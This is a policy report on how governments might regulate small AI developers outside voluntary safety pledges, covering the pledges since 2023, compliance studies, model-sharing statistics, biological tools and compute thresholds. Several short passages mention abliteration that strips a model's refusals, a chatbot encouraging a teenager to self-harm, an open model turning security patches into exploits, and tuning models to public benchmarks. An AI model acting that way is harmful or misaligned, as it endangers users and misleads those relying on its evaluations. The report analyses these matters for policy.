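# Regulating small AI developers that have not joined voluntary industry agreements

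## Voluntary AI agreements and who stays outside them

A voluntary AI agreement is a public pledge by companies to follow certain safety practices, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Governments have gathered several such pledges since 2023, and roughly the same dozen companies account for most of the signatures. Most AI developers are small developers, meaning people or firms that train, modify or package AI models or tools and are much smaller than the leading AI companies. There are thousands of them, most with few users, and nearly all have signed none of these agreements.

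Small AI developers that stay outside voluntary agreements break no rule. A government that wants them to adopt safety practices therefore has to use the law. It can set thresholds above which duties apply, put duties on people who modify models, keep registers, inspect and fine, or work through the firms that supply and host small developers.

### From model to app

A model is a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer or a picture. The developer's computers set these numbers during training by repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with examples from an enormous collection of text or images and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

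Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For language models a standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. Others publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and change these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall them.

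The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further with far less compute than the original training took. By the same formula, fine-tuning the model above on 10 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly one and a half million times less than the first training run. A single rented data-centre chip can do it in an hour or two.

In a hypothetical but typical case, a company trains an image model and publishes the weights. A hobbyist fine-tunes it on a few thousand photographs so that it draws one kind of picture well, and uploads the result to a sharing site. Someone else, who may never have trained a model, rents a server, puts the modified model behind a website with a text box, and takes card payments. The company is the upstream developer, and the hobbyist and the app maker are downstream developers. The sharing site, the cloud provider and the payment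 firm are intermediaries, which small developers depend on to build, host, distribute or charge for a product. Of the three developers, only the company is at all likely to have signed a safety pledge.

### The agreements since 2023

In July 2023 the Biden White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour before release by attacking them (red-teaming), protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to share information about risks, research AI's harms to society, and use AI on large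 social problems.

The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and DALL-E 2, so it excluded almost all developers. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best existing model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor what the companies did afterwards. A company that broke its commitments risked only embarrassment, and only if someone noticed the breach.

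A more international group of sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, including Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Signatories agreed to publish frameworks stating which risks they would regard as intolerable, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below that level. These commitments also carried no penalty for companies that broke them. Many signatories did publish frameworks. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit of February 2025, lists new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42.

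The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, differs from other voluntary agreements in that it is tied to legal duties. The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose" for models that can do many different tasks and fit into many products. The Act already places duties on the providers of these models, and following the code is one way to show that they meet them. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright concern all such providers, while the chapter on safety and security concerns only those with the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute. About two dozen companies had signed by August 2025. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Several very small European firms also signed, which makes the code the main exception to the pattern of only large companies signing.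 A signatory that departs from the code loses this easier way to show compliance. The Act's fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, apply to signatories and non-signatories alike.

In the United States the pledge returned in September 2026. President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being Trump's replacement for "artificial intelligence"). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones of their day:

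- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously promised to take them.

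The accord had no dates until the White House published a timetable on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that the consequences of missing one are unknown.

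The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was issued on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Published lists of its signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including the additions of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Frontier developers committed to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control. The text contains no sanctions for companies that do not meet these commitments. Stanciuc's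 *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

The ten Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026, which came out of talks that King Charles III opened at his Scottish residence in September, are the loosest of these agreements. Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans must stay in control of it (ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). Whether any company signed them is unclear. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants who contributed but does not list signatories, whereas LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several of the same firms signatories. The foundation, which ran the talks, says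 it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, so the principles contain little that a company could be shown to have breached.

The table shows, company by company, how the five agreements that have lists overlap. It uses the first sixteen names for Seoul and the August 2025 list for the EU code.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | White House accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
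| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | One chapter | Yes | No |

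### Who did not sign

Large firms sometimes decline a particular agreement. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the other executives agreed to the September accord, but that neither company signed it. Google and Meta signed that accord but stayed out of the Paris Call six weeks later. One missing signature is weak evidence about how a large firm behaves, since most have made much the same promises elsewhere. Regulators also have little trouble reaching these firms, which have known addresses, legal departments and revenues above almost any threshold a legislature would choose.

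Capable developers abroad are a harder case. No Chinese company appears on the list for the September accord or the Paris Call, although Zhipu.ai signed at Seoul. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also made safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. A foreign developer's decision not to sign a pledge can matter for small developers at home, because open weights cross borders freely. A two-person firm in Ohio or Lyon can build its product on a Chinese open-weight model, and then neither the firm nor the model's developer has promised anything to the firm's government.

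Small developers are outside the agreements because the agreements are aimed at frontier developers. The White House accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, and the specific promises in the Paris Call apply to "developers of frontier models". The organisers do not appear to have approached small developers, though not every agreement excludes them. The EU code is open to any provider of a general-purpose model, and the Prime Minister of Canada described the Paris Call as open to new endorsements.

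One passage of the Paris text does bear on small developers. In it, the frontier companies acknowledged the risk of removing a model's safeguards, "including abliteration", an edit to the weights that strips out a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can attempt this, so the signatories were describing the conduct of people outside the agreement. Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing models, did sign, and as an intermediary it has more practical influence over those people than any other signatory does.

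### Whether signatories keep their promises

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check so far, on the 2023 White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs external red-teaming, and scored all sixteen signatories on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

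The average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, which confirms the rounded figures of 69% and 45% in circulation. The paper gives two scores for Palantir, 36.7% in the text and 47% in the detailed table. The difference equals exactly three indicators, the three on protecting model weights, and the 44.6% average matches the table. The same error accounts for the paper's two averages for weight protection, 17% and 23%. Either figure is the lowest average among the eight commitments, and at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero on weight protection.

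The researchers did not test whether company size explains the gap between the July and September groups, and the scores do not line up with size. Apple, one of the most valuable companies in the world, came last, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Anthropic, founded in 2021 and far smaller than Apple, scored 80%. The September group included IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, none of which scored above 54%.

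Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body for frontier developers, fits the results better. Its six members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. But those six are the July group without Inflection (36.7%), so the effects of signing early and belonging to the forum cannot be separated in these data. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' ordinary business was already closer to the commitments, which seems the most likely explanation. A company whose main product is a frontier model already tests it and publishes reports about it, and some commitments made little sense for signatories that mostly do not develop models. All sixteen companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. The only other point they all earned was for joining a forum for sharing information, and membership of the US AI Safety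 Institute Consortium, which a government body set up, was enough for that.

A company that acted on a commitment can still score zero if it published nothing about what it did, and the companies had promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting. The study also has no comparison group of companies that did not sign, so it cannot show that signing changed anyone's conduct. It includes no small developers, since even Cohere and Inflection had raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

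### Why pledges suit large firms, and the case for them

When a voluntary pledge works, it works through reputation. Wildeford argues that a company that breaks a public promise risks outrage and then government action, and that this risk keeps self-regulation from being merely cosmetic, provided people are watching. The maker of an app with four hundred users gets none of the scrutiny that journalists and ministers give OpenAI, has no public reputation to protect, and can quickly start again under another name.

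Lack of staff is the more obvious obstacle for small developers. A company needs red-teamers, a programme for detecting insider threats and a trust and safety team to meet the 2023 commitments, and a board of directors with independent members to meet the 2026 accord. Large companies already have most of this, and the Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports partly to help its members comply.

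Signing also gives companies a say in industry standards. According to accounts Stan collects, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea for the September accord while sitting beside the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then circulated the draft himself, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support among the lunch guests. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If those standards later become law, the companies with the most to gain or lose will have written the first version without the small developers who will also have to comply.

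The best argument for pledges is that they let a government try a rule before enacting it. Wildeford points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily through industry associations and the Federal Aviation Administration later built its formal rules on them. As a warning against acting too soon, he cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose reviews have delayed clean energy projects for years, contrary to the law's own purpose. The September accord likewise allows that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but finds that it leaves questions open.

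Pledges can acquire some legal force even without a new statute. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do, so a practice that a few companies pledge to follow can become the standard of reasonable care for an industry. That standard can in principle apply to firms that never signed, but a court would enforce it only after someone has suffered harm and sued, and a small developer may have no money to pay damages.

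However, Wildeford himself acknowledges that companies can easily back out of voluntary agreements. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, then dropped the promise in 2025. He also describes a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone gains if all companies are careful, but each company gains more by cutting corners while its rivals hold back. Every firm outside the agreement increases the temptation to cut corners. Aviation also had decades to turn custom into law, and AI probably doesn't have that much time.

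The agreements so far have been poorly run as trials. Wang and colleagues found the 2023 wording too vague to define success, and most of the commitments carried no duty to report results. They think somewhat better of a later White House pledge, the 2024 one against image-based sexual abuse, because it assigned companies tasks according to their role. The choice of participants also limits what the agreements can show about small developers. External auditors and board committees may well prove workable at Google, but a legislator could not learn from that what the same duties would cost a two-person firm with no board.

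## How many small developers there are and what risks they pose

Nobody has counted the world's small AI developers. The usual substitute is the number of models on Hugging Face, which is rising quickly. Hugging Face (2026) said in its spring report that the site grew to more than 2 million public models and 13 million users during 2025. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* puts the number of public models at 2.43 million in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August. It gives no source, but some of its other figures match those Constellation Research quotes from an August report by Hugging Face.

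Hugging Face's newest update, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), came out on 30 November. According to a summary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), Hugging Face now has over 3 million public models and gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of the year. A repository is a folder of files that can hold a model, a dataset or a small app, so the 2 million are not all models.

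Most of these models have hardly any users. According to Hugging Face's spring report, about half had fewer than 200 downloads, and the top 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, took 49.6% of all downloads. The claim about the top 200 is probably a misreading of *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which listed the 200 most downloaded models for each of 265 weeks and merged the lists. The merged list has 2,875 models, and those took 49.6% of downloads. They were about 0.15% of the models then on the site, which is still a tiny share.

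theCUBE Research reports an even longer tail, in which 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and 1.5% of repositories take 99.2% of downloads. Its figures and those of Longpre and colleagues cannot rest on the same measure. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025, whereas theCUBE's percentages leave only about 426,000 a year later, and a model's lifetime total cannot fall. On either count, at least half of public models are close to unused. On theCUBE's, some 44,000 repositories account for nearly all the activity.

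### What downloads measure

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. This left 851,000 of 1.88 million models but kept 97.6% of the downloads. To study trends, they also ignored downloads of any model more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses. For the 2,875 most popular models, paid annotators recorded how each one was made and what it was made from.

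Companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2023 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. Most of that shift had happened by 2023, when individuals already had 34%, and their share fell slightly between 2024 and 2025. The shift followed the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image model that thousands of hobbyists adapted. Two personal accounts, Bingsu and lllyasviel, received 10% of downloads over the whole period, about a quarter of the unaffiliated total.

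The public download counter is much cruder. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports 2.81 billion downloads in 30 days for the 3,000 most downloaded models, based on a July 2026 snapshot. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion in five years. Growth explains some of the difference, but the public counter also includes repeated requests from automated systems. The most downloaded model, with 255 million downloads, turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings. Models that generate text accounted for only 17.6% of downloads in the snapshot.

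Downloads can also understate use. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that a company adds one download when it downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers. Some developers also get their models from other sites, such as ModelScope.

A regulator therefore can't use either figure to count small developers. One person can upload hundreds of models, large companies upload them too (AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 in 2026), and someone who builds an app on another company's online service may upload nothing. Downloads are an even worse guide to harm. The most popular model on the site is harmless search software, while someone could use a model with fifty downloads to run a website that victimises thousands of people. Longpre and colleagues' filter would remove that model from the data, which is reasonable in a study of market share but a serious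 gap for anyone looking for hazards.

Downloads are also shifting to models with less public documentation. Models whose developers had made their training data available fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 and earlier to about 40% in 2025. Models with no documented licence terms rose from 17% to 31%.

### Four kinds of small developer

Smaller model makers train their own general models with a fraction of the leading companies' budgets. They typically cause harm by releasing a capable model after little safety testing, which other people then misuse. There are probably not many of these developers. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 prominent open language models released since ChatGPT, and their breakdown by region names only 24 organisations, including giants such as Google, Alibaba and Tencent. Lambert and Brand leave out obscure developers, but the number of smaller model makers still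 seems more likely to be in the hundreds than the tens of thousands.

Modifiers are far more numerous. They fine-tune existing models, merge them, strip out their safeguards or compress them to run on cheaper machines. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, with 180 to 210 more added each day, but Alibaba put the figure at more than 300,000 in a statement that Fortune (2026) reported the same week. Many of these models are only compressed copies. Three groups that specialise in repackaging models accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. The typical harm comes from a small minority of modifiers who remove a model's refusals or train it to imitate a real person.

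The harm app makers cause usually falls on an identifiable person soon after someone uses the app: a fake nude image of a classmate, a phone scam in a relative's cloned voice, or a companion chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager to self-harm. Public statistics cover app makers less well than the other groups. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million small apps and demonstrations, but most commercial apps run elsewhere.

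The last group, developers of specialised scientific tools, consists largely of university researchers who publish a model alongside a paper. Any one tool is unlikely to contribute to a disaster, but a biological tool could in principle help a malicious user cause an epidemic.

These groups overlap, since the same student can fine-tune a model and sell an app built on it. The distinction still matters for regulation because each group leaves different traces. A model maker needs a lot of computing power, and a modifier usually needs a sharing site. An app maker needs customers and often a way to charge them, while a scientist normally wants to be found and cited.

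### How capabilities reach small developers

The slowest route is falling cost. Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the price of training a model to a given standard every year. If the first developer pays C, the cost falls by a factor of g each year, and a small developer has a budget of B, then the small developer can afford to repeat the work after:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years

Suppose the first training run costs $100 million and the cost of matching it falls fourfold each year, roughly in line with past trends. A small developer with $100,000 could then afford to match it after about five years.

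Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets small developers gain advanced capabilities sooner. A small developer can collect many worked solutions and fine-tune on them instead of rediscovering how to solve the problems. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its large R1 model, and the small models gained much of R1's skill in mathematics and programming.

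Small developers can move even faster with open-weight releases, because they don't have to train anything. According to Hugging Face, interest in a new open model tends to peak almost immediately after release. The most important delay is therefore how long the best open-weight models take to match the leading proprietary ones.

Recent estimates mostly put open-weight models three to six months behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. The latest Hugging Face report gives a lag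 of two to five months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models are 4.4 months behind the best closed models. The estimate is based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For closed models that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74).

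The true delay for small developers is probably longer, partly because public tests can understate it. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the model's score then overstates its general ability.

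The other reason is hardware. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, more than a single data-centre chip normally holds. According to theCUBE Research, models with more than 100 billion parameters account for about 1% of all-time downloads, while those with fewer than 1 billion account for 83%. A small developer can pay a hosting company to run a very large model, but the host can see who the customer is and cut off the service.

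### Biological AI tools

AI tools for biology are the clearest case of small developers creating a potentially large hazard. They predict or design proteins, drugs and genetic sequences. Medical researchers use them constantly, but a few of the tools could also help someone make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. The researchers searched academic databases, then used language models to screen about 34,000 candidate papers and extract details from those that passed. Universities made most of the models. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release, and only 3.2% had any documented safeguard, such as a filter on harmful outputs or limits on who may use the model.

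Even the 3.2% figure overstates how many specialised scientific tools have safeguards, because Epoch AI's count included general chatbots such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Of these frontier language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the rest. The published percentages imply that about 17 of roughly 1,170 specialised tools had safeguards.

Developers that reported no safeguards were not necessarily negligent, since most biological models probably need no special protection. Epoch AI did not assess how dangerous each model was. Its researchers checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard, but the automated search could still have missed some. Existing safeguards can also be undone. When a developer leaves dangerous data out of training but publishes the weights, someone else can fine-tune the model to restore what is missing. Epoch AI removed the safeguard details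 from its public database and shares them only with people who have a legitimate reason to ask.

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, by the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, comes closer to measuring danger by rating individual tools on their potential for misuse. About 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Epoch AI adapted its categories from the index, so a regulator could in principle use Epoch AI's database for coverage and the index to decide which tools deserve attention.

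The essay *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that researchers do not yet know what biological AI models can do, how quickly their capabilities are changing, or which interventions would help. It says RAND Europe is developing an observatory to track the risks.

Biological tools also depend less on computing power than chatbots do. Epoch AI concludes that the supply and quality of data limit them more than compute does, and that even the largest biological training runs used about a hundredth of the compute of frontier training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, tried to account for this by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin, 2025).

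### Whether small developers need rules of their own

Some people would regulate the leading developers and largely leave the rest alone. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown set out the economic reasoning in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. When training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford to reach an existing level of capability, but the biggest spenders can also build more capable models with the same money. Small developers catch up with last year's models while the leaders move further ahead, so dangerous new capabilities should normally appear at a large company first.

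Helen Toner of Georgetown University calls the interval before a dangerous AI capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments cannot prevent the spread indefinitely and should use the interval to build defences. For instance, companies can repair vulnerable software, and suppliers of made-to-order DNA can screen their customers. If the defences are ready in time, it matters less which small developer gets the capability later.

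The evidence supports the first half of this argument. Every estimate of the gap between open-weight and proprietary models finds the proprietary companies ahead. Rules for a few dozen companies would also be far easier to enforce than rules for the owners of 3 million models, most of which have hardly any users.

However, three or four months is very little time to prepare. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and technical defences can be slow to reach the public even after they are built. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page carried a report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Mozilla's security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. The model's developer, Zhipu, had signed the voluntary Seoul commitments, but this did not prevent other people from getting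 access to this ability.

Governments could lengthen the buffer by requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities before the public gets access to a model. Companies know what their models can do at that stage, so reporting would give defenders extra weeks or months. This is a good reason to regulate the leading developers closely, but early reporting would not help with capabilities that are already public.

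The opposing view, based on those capabilities, is that some serious harms already come from small developers. An undressing tool can run on an image model that has been available for years, and a rule about next year's frontier models will not remove it. Voice-cloning scams raise the same problem. Small developers already have the capabilities to cause these harms, so no buffer remains, and the app maker or one of the companies that serve it is often best placed to prevent them.

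The first school's argument applies only partly to biological tools. University groups produce most of them, so a dangerous capability could appear elsewhere before it appears at a leading AI company. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general AI agents may reduce the expertise needed to choose and operate these tools. Safeguards on the leading companies' agents can therefore lower the risk from tools made by others, at least until open-weight agents can give the same help.

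The case for imposing general duties on every small developer is weak, since most of the burden would fall on people whose models are harmless or unused. The case is much stronger for rules that target a harmful use, such as making fake nude images, or a dangerous capability, such as those of the highest-risk biological tools. Such rules would apply to developers because of what their products do, regardless of the developer's size.

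## Thresholds based on training compute

Most laws on advanced AI models apply once a model's training compute passes a threshold, regardless of what the product does. They therefore cover companies that build very large models but usually not hobbyists who adapt small ones.

Lawmakers would rather regulate by risk, but nobody can measure a model's risk directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between the quality that deserves scrutiny and something officials can measure. Because risk also varies continuously, some developers just above a threshold will be no more dangerous than others just below it.

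Training compute is a convenient substitute for measuring a model's ability directly. A developer has to reserve chips before a large training run, so it can estimate the total in advance and find out which duties will apply. An official can check the figure afterwards against the model's size, the amount of training data or the bill for the chips. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls compute a useful proxy for ability because models trained with more of it tend to do better on benchmarks.

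A high threshold also exempts small developers by design. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers this a key advantage, because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and they do them only once or twice a year.

Checks on training compute are weaker in practice than in theory. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on self-reported figures from developers, and none has an independent technical means of confirming them or detecting undisclosed training runs.

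### How to estimate training compute

The standard estimate of training compute for language models is C = 6ND, where C is the compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N, which brings the total to about 6N operations per token.

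A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. For one with 70 billion parameters and the same data, the formula gives:

C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

These are roughly the sizes of the two Llama 3 models that Meta released in April 2024.

Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N should include only the parameters used per token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token. Its training on 15.5 trillion tokens works out to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model.

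Someone who knows only the hardware can make a separate estimate:

C = chips × seconds × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved

Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second, often abbreviated to FLOPS, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, the total number of operations. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second and might achieve 40% of that in training. At that rate, a thousand of them would take three weeks to train the smaller model above and six months to train the larger one. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models accept either method. A regulator who has both the model's description and the cloud provider's records can use both methods and compare the results.

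The same arithmetic gives the cost of reaching a threshold. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $140,000, and the cost rises in proportion to compute. These estimates are for the final run only, not staff, experiments or failed attempts.

### What each threshold triggers

| Threshold | Where it applies | Main duties | Chip rental for a run this size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
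| 10²³ FLOP | EU (indicative) | Document the model, inform downstream developers, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data | $140,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and some other states | Publish a transparency report, with further duties for large companies | $140 million |

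The 10²³ threshold appears in the Commission's guidelines, not in the EU AI Act itself. It is meant to help companies judge whether they provide a general-purpose AI model. The model must also be able to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. A model that does one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, falls outside the definition even if its training compute exceeded the threshold. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties in the table unless the model poses systemic risk.

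The EU AI Act itself sets the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A model trained with more compute than this is presumed to have capabilities that create "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception.

Both worked examples exceed the EU's lower threshold, by factors of about 7 and 63, but neither reaches 10²⁵. The larger model would need 1.6 times as much compute to reach 10²⁵ and 16 times as much to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶.

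The July 2026 revision of the Act kept the EU's duties in place. An article in the National Law Review says it postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, including those on systemic risk. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* also finds that the revision rolled back nothing already in force. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026.

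California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP remains in force. According to the National Law Review, the law mainly requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model above that threshold, and the most demanding duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models. There is no equivalent federal threshold because in January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, which had used the same figure.

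California may soon change its approach. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should update the definition. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* went further, proposing baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that wording would end the exemption for small developers.

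### How many models exceed the thresholds

A regulator's job depends heavily on how many models a threshold covers. Kumar and Manning (2025) give the most detailed forecast of that number in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They first projected how much compute the world would use for AI, then worked out how many models of each size that compute could produce.

To estimate total compute, Kumar and Manning combined two growth rates. The first, 6.3-fold a year, was the growth in training compute between 2017 and 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. The second, 3.4-fold a year, was a projection based on the supply of chips, their efficiency and the share going to AI. They gave the second rate three times the weight of the first, which they admit was a subjective choice, and arrived at about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training models for public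 release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The rest would go to experiments and to running finished models.

The paper then divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In the past data, each group of models ten times as large as the group below it consistently received between 8 and 13 times as much compute. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, received 90% of all training compute. Models between 10 and 100 times smaller than Gemini Ultra received 8.6%. The next group received about 1%, although the paper's table prints this as 0.010%, apparently because someone added a percent sign to a fraction.

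The forecast also depends on how much of each year's training compute goes into the largest run. That share was 46% in 2020 and 15% in 2022. A smaller share leaves room for more models trained with nearly as much compute as the largest, and Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train models at that scale.

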